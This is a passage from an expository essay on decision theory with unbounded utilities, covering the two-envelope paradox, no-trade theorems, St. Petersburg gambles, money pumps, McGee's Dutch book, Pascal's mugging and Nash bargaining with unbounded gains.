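Suppose the largest possible pair is 512 and 1,024 dollars, with the other probabilities scaled up slightly to compensate. If Anne finds 1,024, she knows she would lose 512 by swapping. This happens about 0.44% of the time, so the loss averages 2.26 dollars per round and exactly cancels her expected gains at all the smaller amounts. The gains and losses must cancel because every possible exchange, such as 8 for 16, counts once as a gain at the smaller amount and once as a loss at the larger one.

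Clark and Shackel write that everybody agrees on the solution when the amounts have an upper bound. According to *Two Envelope Paradox Solution*, a survey on a personal website, Broome proved in an appendix that the paradox can't arise if the expected amount is finite, even without an upper bound.

Philosophers have mostly dealt with the infinite case by denying that Anne's calculations justify swapping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*, if the expected amount is finite, the argument for swapping has false premises, and if it is infinite, the conclusion doesn't follow. The supplement also reports that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reject the principle that if one option has the higher expectation given each possible observation, it has the higher expectation overall. Norton's *Exchange paradox* argues that a decision to swap must rest on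 the sum of all the expectations, and that this sum has no meaningful value.

That seems right before Anne opens her envelope, since the two envelopes are then identical to her. It is less convincing once she has found 8 dollars, because she then faces an ordinary bet with two possible outcomes and nothing infinite in it.

Risk aversion can remove the reason to swap. If the farmer from the earlier examples, whose utility for x sacks of grain is √x, found x sacks in her envelope, she would value the other at about 0.99·√x, so she would keep hers unless it held a single sack. But if the prizes grew faster, with 4ⁿ sacks in one envelope and 4ⁿ⁺¹ in the other, she would again want to swap. Menger's reply to Cramér and Bernoulli used larger prizes in the same way.

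### The no-trade theorem

A theorem in economics seems to rule out such exchanges. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season and wonders whether to speculate on it. The paper's answer builds on a 1976 result by Robert Aumann. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann proved that two people with the same prior probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event.

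Milgrom and Stokey consider traders who are risk-averse or risk-neutral, start from a Pareto-optimal allocation, and agree on how to interpret new information. Each then learns something privately. If it is common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then every trader is indifferent between making it and not. If the traders are all strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

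A willingness to trade reveals information. In one example, two risk-neutral people bet a dollar on an event related to a signal that runs from 1 to 5. The first can tell only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and the second whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. When the signal is 3, each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so naive bettors would both accept. But the second bettor would refuse at signal 1. If the first sees {1, 2} and the second accepts, the signal must therefore be 2, where the odds are against the first bettor, so the first refuses too. The same reasoning, starting from signal 5, rules out bets at 5 and 4. That leaves only signal 3, where the bet is even, and any risk aversion rules that out too.

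When the envelopes have a largest possible amount, the players never swap, for the same reason. If that amount is 1,024 dollars, whoever has it refuses. A player with 512 can then infer that anyone who accepts has 256, so this player also refuses, and so on down to 1 dollar. In Broome's version there is no largest amount, so nobody refuses, and neither player learns anything from the other's offer to swap. It is common knowledge that both players want the exchange.

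The proof is short for a bet between two risk-neutral people with the same prior. Let f be the amount that Ben pays Anne, which is negative when she pays him, and suppose both are willing to bet no matter what they observe.

1. Take each thing that Anne might observe, multiply her expected gain by the probability of that observation, and add up the results. No term is negative, so the total, E[f], is at least zero. It is greater than zero if any observation of positive probability makes her expect a gain.
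2. Do the same for Ben. His total, E[−f], is also at least zero.
3. Add the two totals. Since E[f] + E[−f] = E[f − f] = 0, both must be zero, so neither player ever expects to gain.

The first two steps add up the same payments in different groups, one set for Anne's observations and one for Ben's. With finitely many states, which is what Milgrom and Stokey assume, the grouping can't matter. With infinitely many, it is safe if the expected size of the payment, E|f|, is finite. In Broome's exchange, a payment of 2ⁿ dollars has probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, so

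E|f| = 1/3 + 4/9 + 16/27 + …

which diverges. Anne's total and Ben's total are both +∞, and step 3 would require them to add up to zero. This is the Pasadena game's dependence on the order of summation again, except that each player's information now supplies the order.

If E|f| is finite, the proof works unchanged for a countably infinite set of states. Two traders with a common prior can therefore have unbounded utilities and still avoid Anne and Ben's position if they consider only bets with finite expected payments.

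### No-trade theorems for infinitely many states

Jean Tirole, who published his own version of the theorem in 1982, thought it clear that the result held for much more general probability spaces. Green (2012), in *Events Concerning Knowledge*, disagrees. Financial models usually have uncountably many states, since, for instance, asset returns can take any real value. Green constructs a simple-looking case in which the event that a scientist knows a product to be harmful has no defined probability, so a manufacturer whose profit depends on that event has no defined expected utility, even though only two payoffs are possible. Green excludes such cases by restricting how agents' information can divide up the states. He extends Aumann's theorem to this setting but leaves open whether the no-trade theorem holds there.

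Other work looks for the exact condition on beliefs that prevents trade. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) gives three theorems. Each pairs a kind of common prior with a kind of trade that is possible exactly when the traders lack such a prior. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, extend one of these pairings to infinite state spaces. They call a bet acceptable if no player expects to lose in any state and at least one player expects to gain in at least one state. They prove that such a bet exists exactly when the players' beliefs fail a condition called strong consistency. In a finite space, strong consistency amounts to a common prior that gives positive probability to everything a player might observe. They show that in an infinite space, a single probability distribution cannot in general represent it. The theorem also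 holds for finitely additive probabilities, the kind that Schervish and colleagues' trader has.

Hellman and Pintér require bets to be bounded, which excludes Broome's swap. The requirement matters because any limit on the payment leads to refusals. Suppose Anne and Ben agree that no more than 1,024 dollars will change hands. Someone who finds 2,048 dollars or more then wins 1,024 with probability 2/5 and loses 1,024 with probability 3/5, so they refuse. By the same reasoning as before, someone who finds a smaller amount then refuses too, for each smaller amount in turn.

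Anne wants to swap once she has seen her own amount, but she has no reason to before then. *Ex Ante versus Interim rationality and the existence of bubbles* (Bhattacharyya and Lipman, 1992) uses the same distinction. Economists commonly read Tirole as proving that finitely many rational traders with a common prior can't produce a price bubble. Bhattacharyya and Lipman construct one in which traders pay ever higher prices for an asset they all know is worthless. They require each trader's strategy to be optimal only given what that trader already knows, and argue that this is the relevant test because traders have their information before they trade. By the proof above, though, finitely many risk-neutral traders with a common prior can all expect a strict gain from such a bubble only if those gains have no finite expectation.

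### Selling a St. Petersburg gamble

Anne and Ben swap money that is already in the envelopes, but someone who buys a St. Petersburg gamble gets only a promise that the seller may be unable to keep. Paul Samuelson argued in 1960 that the gamble would never be sold, because no seller would accept what any buyer would pay. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argued that no rational person would believe the promise, and that the gamble is therefore no argument against valuing money in proportion to its amount.

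Suppose the seller has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about 1.1 trillion, and hands over all of it if the prize is larger. Each of the first 40 prizes still contributes one dollar to the expectation. The coin lands tails 40 times in a row with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, and the seller then pays 2⁴⁰ dollars, which contributes one more:

½·2 + ¼·4 + … + 2⁻⁴⁰·2⁴⁰ + 2⁻⁴⁰·2⁴⁰ = 41

A gamble with an infinite expectation is now worth 41 dollars. Doubling the seller's fortune adds one dollar to the gamble's value, and a seller with 2²⁰ dollars, about a million, can offer a gamble worth only 21 dollars.

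Two risk-neutral parties could trade at exactly 41 dollars, but neither would gain anything. Samuelson's conclusion also holds for the limited gamble if both parties are risk-averse. With a square-root utility for money, the trillionaire would need about 43 dollars to accept the small risk of ruin, and a buyer who owned 100 dollars would pay at most about 9.70 dollars.

The price of 41 dollars holds only if the buyer is certain that the seller's fortune is limited. If she gives any positive probability to the seller's being able to pay every prize, the expectation is infinite again, as Hájek and Smithson's reply to Jeffrey implies. Shapley's objection applies to the envelopes, since someone has to fill them. If Anne is certain of an upper limit on that person's fortune, the amounts have a maximum and the paradox disappears.

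### Pooling gambles and pooling losses

Two people who each hold a St. Petersburg gamble can find a deal that both prefer before either sees a result. *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers* (Csörgő and Simons, 2006) analyzes an agreement to split their total winnings equally. If the two winnings are X₁ and X₂, the total has the same probability distribution as 2X₁ plus a bonus, where the bonus is X₂ if X₂ is no larger than X₁ and zero otherwise. Each player's half therefore has the same distribution as X₁ plus half the bonus, which is never negative. The average bonus is 2 ducats, so by this comparison each player gains an average of one ducat, although together they receive exactly what they would have received without the agreement.

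Relative expectation, which subtracts payoffs state by state, can't justify this deal because the expected value of ½X₂ − ½X₁ is undefined. Csörgő and Simons compare distributions instead. For every amount x, they take the probability that the first gamble pays more than x, subtract the corresponding probability for the second, and add up the differences over all x. When both gambles have finite expectations, the result is the difference between those expectations. The half share of the pool is at least as likely as a single gamble to exceed any given amount, a relation called stochastic dominance. If the expectations were finite, the half share would have the same mean as a single gamble, so it could dominate only if the two distributions were identical.

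With three players, an equal split no longer has this advantage. A third of the total is more likely than a single gamble to exceed some amounts and less likely to exceed others, and the comparison has no defined value. But if each player keeps half of their own winnings and gives a quarter to each of the others, everyone gains 1.5 ducats. Csörgő and Simons prove that the comparison has a defined value exactly when every share is zero or a power of ½ (1, ½, ¼ and so on), and that the gain is then the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ. Kevei, in *Generalized n-Paul paradox*, finds that with a biased coin and more than two players, the pooled winnings generally do not dominate individual ones.

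If the payoffs are losses, an average that is more likely to be large is a reason not to pool. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, apply this to insurance. Take a loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x of at least 1. Its mean is infinite, and it exceeds 20 with probability 5%. If two agents with independent losses of this kind take half of each, the probability that an agent loses more than t is

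1/t + ln(2t − 1)/(2t²)

The first term is the probability without pooling, so pooling raises the probability of a loss above any threshold greater than 1. With pooling, each agent loses more than 20 with probability about 5.5%, and the loss that an agent exceeds 5% of the time rises from 20 to about 21.7.

Chen and colleagues study a market in which each agent starts with one such loss and can pay others to take any part of it. In every equilibrium, each agent bears the whole of one loss, either their own or another agent's. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains that when losses have finite means, agents who judge risk by expected shortfall, the average of their worst outcomes, instead share the losses in proportion to their initial exposures.

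The result depends on several assumptions. The losses must follow the same distribution, apart from the size of each agent's exposure, and belong to a class called super-Pareto, whose tails are at least as heavy as in the example. They must be independent or tend to offset one another. The agents must also be able to rank these losses. They can't use expected shortfall or most risk-averse expected utilities, because both would be infinite. They can use value-at-risk, the level that a loss exceeds with some fixed small probability, or some expected utilities, such as that of an agent with limited liability. Agents can still gain from trading with outsiders who have no losses of their own and tolerate more risk.

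Chen and colleagues cite studies whose estimates for cyber losses and nuclear accidents imply infinite means, while estimates for earthquakes imply infinite means in some cases and finite means in others. They concede that no dataset can establish that a mean is infinite. Whether it is may not matter much to agents who use value-at-risk. If a contract capped each loss in the example at 1,000, every mean would be finite, but an agent holding half of each loss would still have the same 5.5% probability of losing more than 20, so these agents would still refuse to pool.

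## Sequences of offers that exploit an unbounded utility

An agent with unbounded utility can also lose through a series of trades, even if she has good reason to accept each one when it is offered. A series of trades that brings her back to where she started with less money is a money pump. A set of bets that together guarantee a loss is a Dutch book. Both are standard ways of arguing that someone's preferences are incoherent, and philosophers have used both against unbounded utility.

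### Swapping a known result for a fresh gamble

Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, for whom twice as much money is always twice as good. Suppose Lin holds ticket A, which pays the prize of a St. Petersburg gamble in coins. The issuer has promised that once the tosses for A are over, she may pay ten coins to exchange it for ticket B, a new St. Petersburg gamble on a different coin.

1. The tosses end and Lin learns what A is worth, say 16 coins.
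2. B has an infinite expectation even after the fee, so she prefers it to 16 coins and swaps.
3. She would have swapped after any other result too, even if A had paid 1,048,576 coins.
4. Before the tosses for A, she can therefore predict that she will end up with B and ten coins fewer. But at that point A and B offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so she will have paid ten coins for a prospect no better than the one she held.

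The issuer can then make the same offer for B. After a hundred rounds, Lin has paid 1,000 coins for a ticket with the same odds as her first.

Lin is certain to pay the fee, but she may not end up worse off, because B may pay far more than A. Russell and Isaacs make a loss certain by adding an earlier choice. Suppose the fee is 100 coins, and Lin can pay 50 beforehand to avoid both hearing A's result and receiving the offer. She knows that she will swap if she hears the result. Before hearing it, she prefers A minus 50 coins to B minus 100, so she pays the 50. However the coins land, she ends up 50 coins poorer than if she had heard the result and kept A.

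This works because no result is good enough to make Lin keep A. If the issuer's fortune limits each prize to 2⁴⁰ coins, a ticket is worth 41 coins. With a fee of ten coins, Lin then swaps only if A pays 16 or less. The right to swap is worth about 25 coins to her, so she has no reason to avoid learning A's result.

Whether the exchange happens also depends on the issuer's preferences. Once A has come up 16, an issuer who values money as Lin does would rather pay her the 16 coins than take ten and owe her a fresh gamble. So the issuer must either commit to the exchange before the tosses or care less than Lin does about enormous sums.

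Lin could also escape the argument by leaving some pairs of prospects unranked. Russell and Isaacs assume that she can compare any two, but relative expectation theory does not define a comparison between gambles on different coins. A trader who relied on that theory alone would therefore not have preferred A to B minus ten coins. But she would still pay ten coins a round for as long as the offers continued.

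### What Countable Independence demands

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to a mismatch between her present preferences and the ones she will have when she knows more. The statistician Leonard Savage's Sure-Thing Principle rules out this mismatch for questions with finitely many possible answers. If an agent would find B at least as good as A whichever answer she learned, then she should find B at least as good as A now.

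Russell and Isaacs extend the principle to questions with infinitely many answers, as long as each answer has a positive probability. Lin violates the extended version. To satisfy it, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other, because she would prefer B whatever she learned about A's result, and A whatever she learned about B's. The same principle is called Countable Independence when it is applied to mixtures of prospects.

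Their case for the extension is that the usual arguments for Savage's principle don't depend on how many answers a question has. An agent who violates either version can end up with a plan that is worse in every state than another plan she could have followed. She may also pay to avoid information, which expected utility maximizers never do in suitably ideal conditions, and she may reject the advice of a friend who shares her beliefs and tastes but knows more than she does. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary. For example, someone about to look out of the window has no finite list of everything that might be there.

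Countable Independence requires a condition that Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness, which says that there is no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. Lin violates Limitedness, as does anyone else with an unbounded utility function who can rank all the prospects involved. Maggie, who values the aquarium infinitely more than the park, satisfies it. Limitedness and ordinary independence together imply Countable Independence. Preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when they can be represented by assigning each outcome a list of numbers between −1 and 1, possibly infinitely long, and comparing prospects by the expected first entry, then by the expected second entry if those tie, and so on.

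One odd consequence is that each good in an endless sequence can be infinitely less important than the one before it, but not infinitely more important. For example, over an endless series of days, a person may value each day's happiness infinitely more than the next day's, but not infinitely more than the previous day's.

Russell and Isaacs also use Lin's ticket to argue against richer number systems for utility. Any certain payment worth more than every finite sum is better than the gamble, because the gamble always pays a finite sum. Any other certain payment is worse, so the only fair price for the ticket is another gamble. This is a problem for Ord's valuation, because a certain outcome worth log₂(ω) would beat every finite prize and would therefore be better than the gamble, not equal to it.

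Russell and Isaacs are not sure that Countable Independence is true, however. They quote an objection by the philosopher Vann McGee that someone with bounded utility must be willing to give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, if the happiness would start far enough in the future. They agree that this preference seems weird.

### McGee's Dutch book

McGee nevertheless published an argument for bounded utility in 1999, using infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present the bets as follows. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and the bets depend on when that happens:

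| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails comes on toss 1 | 9 if tails comes on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails comes on toss 2 | 21 if tails comes on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails comes on toss 3 | 45 if tails comes on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The list continues forever. Each loss is 2 more than double the previous loss, and each gain is 3 more than double the previous gain. Every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to 2. But someone who accepts all the bets always loses one coin overall. If tails comes on toss 3, for instance, she wins 21 on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4.

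Someone who takes only the first ten bets wins 3,069 coins with probability 1/1,024, breaks even with the same probability, and otherwise loses one coin. Her expected gain is just under 2 coins. Each further bet roughly doubles the prize and halves her chance of getting it. If she takes every bet, she never gets the prize, because there is no last bet.

Arntzenius and colleagues want decision theory to allow unbounded utility, so they look for another source of the problem. They compare the bets to a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden, a loss that outweighs any amount of apple. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because adding one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, yet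 taking them all is worse than taking none. This can happen even if her utility is bounded, since there is only one apple.

If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she is choosing among sets of pieces. No set is best, because adding one more piece would improve any finite set, but she can easily find a set that is better than the whole apple. Similarly, McGee's bettor does well to accept a large finite number of bets. Each bet is worth taking, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all.

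If Eve decides one piece at a time, she needs the power to bind herself, which means settling her later choices in advance so that she can't revise them. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't do this and believes her present choice has no influence on later ones, she is right to take each piece, and she loses the Garden without having made a mistake. They imagine the same problem with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each advising on one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist, who treats her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose, would see a reason to recommend refusing it, but Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reasoning.

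Transfers within an infinite group can also make every member richer. In another of their examples, friend 1 gives friend 0 one dollar, friend 2 gives friend 1 two dollars, and so on without end. Each friend receives one dollar more than they give.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, endorsed their reply to McGee in *Trust in Bayes* and added that bounding utility would not help. Someone whose utility can't exceed 1 might be offered a utility of 0.50 today, 0.75 if she waits until tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on. If she always waits for the next offer, she gets nothing. A commenter objected that when utility is bounded, the expected value of the whole set of bets equals the sum of their separate expected values, so judging them one by one is safe. Both points seem right. A bound on utility blocks McGee's bets, but it doesn't help someone who can wait forever,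 because that problem doesn't involve probabilities.

### Whether binding helps with finitely many choices

Lin's case is harder for Arntzenius and colleagues, because she can lose money on a finite number of offers. They discuss a similar two-round game with tickets whose values follow a distribution much like Broome's. A player learns the value of ticket A and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The organizers then erase her memory of A's value, tell her the value of B, and let her pay a cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Each offer has a positive expected value, so she accepts both and is certain to lose two cents. Arntzenius and colleagues say that she makes no mistake in either round and lacks only the ability to bind herself.

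Russell and Isaacs find two arguments in this defence. The first is that an agent with infinitely many plans may find that every plan is worse than some other, so she is hardly to blame for choosing a bad one. They reply that Lin could have heard the result and kept A, a plan that no other plan beats in every state. The second is that an agent has to justify each choice but not the sequence. This would excuse Lin, but it has nothing to do with infinity and would equally excuse someone who violates Savage's original principle.

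Lin makes only one or two choices, but her case still involves an infinity, because before the tosses she could plan to swap after some of A's infinitely many possible results and not others. Suppose she binds herself to swap if A pays 1,024 coins or less and to keep A otherwise. If we ignore the small fee, this plan nearly doubles her chance of winning any given prize above 1,024 coins, compared with keeping A whatever it pays. A higher limit is better still by her standards. But with no limit, she always swaps and ends up with B minus ten coins, which is no better than A minus ten coins.

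So Lin is in Eve's position, with possible results in place of pieces of apple. The reply to McGee shows why she needn't plan to swap after every result, but not how to resist swapping once she has heard a particular one. If she hasn't bound herself to a limit, she swaps. If she has bound herself to a limit of 1,024 and A pays 2,048, she has to turn down a gamble she values above any finite sum.

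Philosophers disagree about what follows from such cases. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, recommends against excusing a decision rule on the grounds that binding would have prevented the disaster, and argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that if binding and similar solutions fail, money-pump arguments are at fault, because they also work against agents whose preferences have no obvious defect.

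### Pascal's mugging

A single offer may be enough to take a trader's money if the other party can name any payoff. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, an enormous number, if refused. In a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom, the mugger offers a reward instead. The mugger first asks Pascal how likely it is that the mugger would keep a promise to perform magic, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected payoff is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

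In general, let N be the promised payoff and p(N) the probability that the agent gets it by paying. If the price is 5 units of utility, she pays when

p(N) · N > 5

If she assigns the same probability p to every promise, she accepts any offer with N above 5/p. With p = 10⁻²⁰, a promise of N = 10²¹ has an expected value of 10. She can refuse every offer only if p(N) is at most 5/N for every N, so her probability has to fall at least as fast as 1/N. A simplicity prior doesn't make it fall that fast.

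Even if the probability she gives to a stake of N units falls in proportion to 1/N, her expected utility can be infinite. Suppose she gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to the hypothesis that 2ⁿ units are at stake, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis contributes 1 to her expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them, so the sum is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg gamble.

Paying makes sense only if it raises the probability of the good outcome. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that it might not, since a being with such powers could just as well kill the people because she paid. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky worried that unless the possibilities cancel exactly, the tiny difference that remains will outweigh everything else. He was thinking of an AI built on a simplicity prior, which would not dismiss the offer as a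 person might.

### Replies to the mugger

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for p(N) to fall in proportion to 1/N. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N has that control, so anyone who is told she has it should start with a probability of about 1/N. The expected number of lives she saves by paying then no longer grows with N.

The penalty makes such claims very hard to believe, even when they are true. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who initially gave his claim a probability below one in a googolplex should apparently still be convinced that the offer is bogus. With a penalty of exactly 1/N, evidence that favours the stranger's story by a million to one raises the expected benefit to about a million lives. The person should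 then pay him while remaining almost certain that he is lying. Hanson's argument also doesn't apply directly to Bostrom's version, where Pascal is promised a longer life for himself and controls nobody else's fate.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the simpler response of being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It accepts that someone who assigns lower probabilities to larger payoffs can still favour some long shots.

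Another reply is to adopt a policy of refusing such offers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post warned that if an agent responds to large enough numbers, anyone who learns this could exploit her. But the most she can lose by attracting muggers is everything she has. If that has a finite value and her utility is unbounded, a mugger can name a payoff that outweighs it.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal decides in advance how to answer tomorrow's muggers and binds himself to his plan. If he expects to update his probabilities correctly, the best plan by his own standards is to pay whenever the offer will look good at the time. Planning ahead would therefore not change what Pascal does, although it would save Lin from her loss.

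Pascal's best plan can change if he expects to misjudge the probabilities. Suppose half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger promises enough days to be worth 1.5 in expectation by Pascal's guess, a 50% return on his wallet. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are actually worth about 0.75 days in expectation. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth about 7,500. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. If he tends to overestimate small probabilities, he should discount his estimates further, but the discount is always finite, so some offers are still large enough for him to accept.

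A simpler defence is to bound the agent's utility. If no outcome is worth more than 5/p to her, the mugger can't name one that would make her pay.

### Exploitation and risky purchases

*Notes on Pascal's mugging* (Branwen 2009) reports the general view that an agent who falls for the mugging is a money pump and therefore irrational. But Pascal's payment differs from Lin's. A money pump or Dutch book exploits an agent if her choices leave her worse off, in every possible outcome, than another course she could have taken. A risky purchase may lose almost every time, but it pays off in at least one possible outcome, and the buyer thinks that chance is worth the price.

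By this standard, Pascal makes a risky purchase. He almost certainly loses his wallet, but he gains 10¹⁸ happy days if the promise is true. He would have approved of the deal the day before. Lin pays 50 coins to prevent a choice she can foresee and doesn't want to make. A mugger who knows he has no powers does cheat Pascal, but a forger can cheat an art buyer with bounded utility in the same way.

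An endless series of muggings would be more like McGee's bets. Suppose the mugger's first promise has a ½ chance of being true, the second ¼, the third ⅛, and so on, and he always names a payoff large enough that Pascal pays. Since these chances add up to a finite number, with probability 1 only finitely many promises come true, so Pascal pays infinitely many fees for a finite reward. If the series stops after any finite number of muggings, he has again made only risky purchases with a positive expected gain.

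The mugger may not need to lie. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities that everyday actions affect it. Someone who refuses Bostrom's mugger because he is probably lying needs a different reason to refuse this one.

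## Dividing the gains when one party's utility has no ceiling

In most trades both parties have a say in the terms, whereas Pascal can only accept or refuse the terms the mugger sets. The farmer and the miller have to agree on a single price between 25 and 50 sacks for the harvest. Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing that price, but the best-known ones assume a limit on how much each party can gain.

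### Two rules for splitting the gains

Let d_A and d_B be the utilities that parties A and B get without a deal, and let x_A and x_B be their utilities from some deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes

(x_A − d_A) · (x_B − d_B)

among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal. If the miller pays p sacks for the harvest, the farmer gains √p − 5 and the miller gains 50 − p. The product of these gains is largest at p ≈ 36.92, a little above the 36 sacks in the original example.

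Maximizing a product may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from a few axioms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists them as follows:

- Pareto optimality: the rule selects only Pareto-optimal deals.
- Invariance: rescaling a party's utility function makes no difference to which deal the rule selects.
- Anonymity: if the parties trade places, their payoffs trade places too, and nothing else changes.
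- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the selected one does not, the rule still selects it.

Under certain conditions on the set of reachable utilities, Nash's solution is the only rule that satisfies all four.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. Let m_A be the highest utility A could get from any deal that leaves B no worse off than no deal, and define m_B in the same way. Their solution is the Pareto-optimal deal at which

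(x_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (x_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

so each party gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. The farmer could gain at most √50 − 5 ≈ 2.07 and the miller at most 25. Each gets about 52% of that at a price of 36.96 sacks, so here the two rules differ by less than a twentieth of a sack.

This solution satisfies a monotonicity axiom instead of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If new deals become possible that raise A's best possible utility but not B's, A should not end up with less than before.

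### What the rules assume about the reachable deals

*Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets* (2021) states Nash's theorem for a set of reachable utility pairs that is convex and compact (closed and bounded).

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The set of possible utility pairs is convex whenever the parties can settle on a lottery between two deals. Convexity guarantees a single answer, because the logarithm of the Nash product curves downwards and can't have two separate peaks in a convex set. Without lotteries, the parties might have to choose between the pairs (1, ½) and (½, 1), which have the same product. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states more generally that a set without convexity may have several maximizers.

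A closed set includes its boundary. If two people could reach any pair of utilities that adds up to less than 1, but no pair that adds up to exactly 1, the set of reachable pairs would not be closed, and they could improve slightly on any deal.

The last condition, boundedness, applies to the deals within reach, not to the utility functions. The farmer's utility for grain has no ceiling, but she and the miller can never have more than 200 sacks between them, so their bargain has a solution. The condition fails when the parties can reach outcomes that are arbitrarily good for one of them.

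### A bargain that can always be improved

Bargaining theorists usually exclude such cases at the start. The following example is therefore not a published result, though it follows directly from the published definitions. A and B have to agree on one outcome from a list, or on a lottery over the list:

- If they fail to agree, both get 0.
- B's favourite outcome gives A 0 and B 1.
- For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, outcome n gives A 2ⁿ and B 0.

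Suppose A and B choose outcome n with probability 2^(−n/2), and B's favourite outcome otherwise. A's expected utility is 2^(−n/2) · 2ⁿ = 2^(n/2), and B's is 1 − 2^(−n/2).

| n | Chance of outcome n | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 | 1/32 | 32 | 0.969 | 31 |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 1,023 |
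| 40 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 | 1,048,575 |

Both parties prefer each row to the one above it, and the table could go on forever, so the Nash product, 2^(n/2) − 1, has no maximum. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) describes a version of the rule that can give the parties unequal weights. Here it would maximize x_A^w · x_B^(1−w), which also grows without limit for any w strictly between 0 and 1.

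No deal that gives A anything is Pareto-optimal. Replacing each outcome n in such a deal with outcome n + 1 doubles A's utility and leaves B no worse off. This also improves a deal that contains a St. Petersburg gamble over the outcomes, since A gets twice as much however the coin falls. The only Pareto-optimal deal gives B's favourite outcome with certainty, which leaves A with nothing.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fails at an earlier step. A's largest possible gain is infinite, so any finite gain is a zero fraction of it. The rule requires B to get the same fraction of his own largest gain, so he would gain nothing, and no such deal is Pareto-optimal.

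Suppose some deal benefits B without harming A, and A's possible gains have no limit among the deals that don't harm B. If a coin toss decides between the first deal and one of the others, B's expected gain is at least half of what the first deal gives him, and A's can be as large as she likes if the other deal is good enough for her. So whenever the parties can use lotteries, the Nash product in such a bargain has no maximum, whatever the particular numbers. If B's utility also has no ceiling, they have no Pareto-optimal deal.

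Economists also support Nash's solution with a model of haggling that doesn't start from axioms. In Ariel Rubinstein's version, the parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal the talks may break down for good. As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. But in the example above, A has no best offer. Because the talks may break down, B will accept some expected utility b below 1. A can offer him slightly more than b and put the remaining probability on outcome 10, outcome 100, or any later one. The game therefore has no equilibrium if the parties keep to deals with finite expected utilities.

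A and B could sensibly settle at n = 40, where B is within a millionth of the most he could get and A has over a million. This resembles the advice to Eve to take a large finite number of apple pieces. But this advice doesn't specify where to stop, and A has a reason to ask for one more revision whatever they have just agreed.

### Capping A's utility

Suppose that A's utility can't exceed some number M. To keep the arithmetic simple, let M be a power of 2, so that one of the outcomes gives her exactly M. The Pareto-optimal deals are the lotteries that produce this outcome with probability q and B's favourite outcome otherwise. Each is worth qM to A and 1 − q to B.

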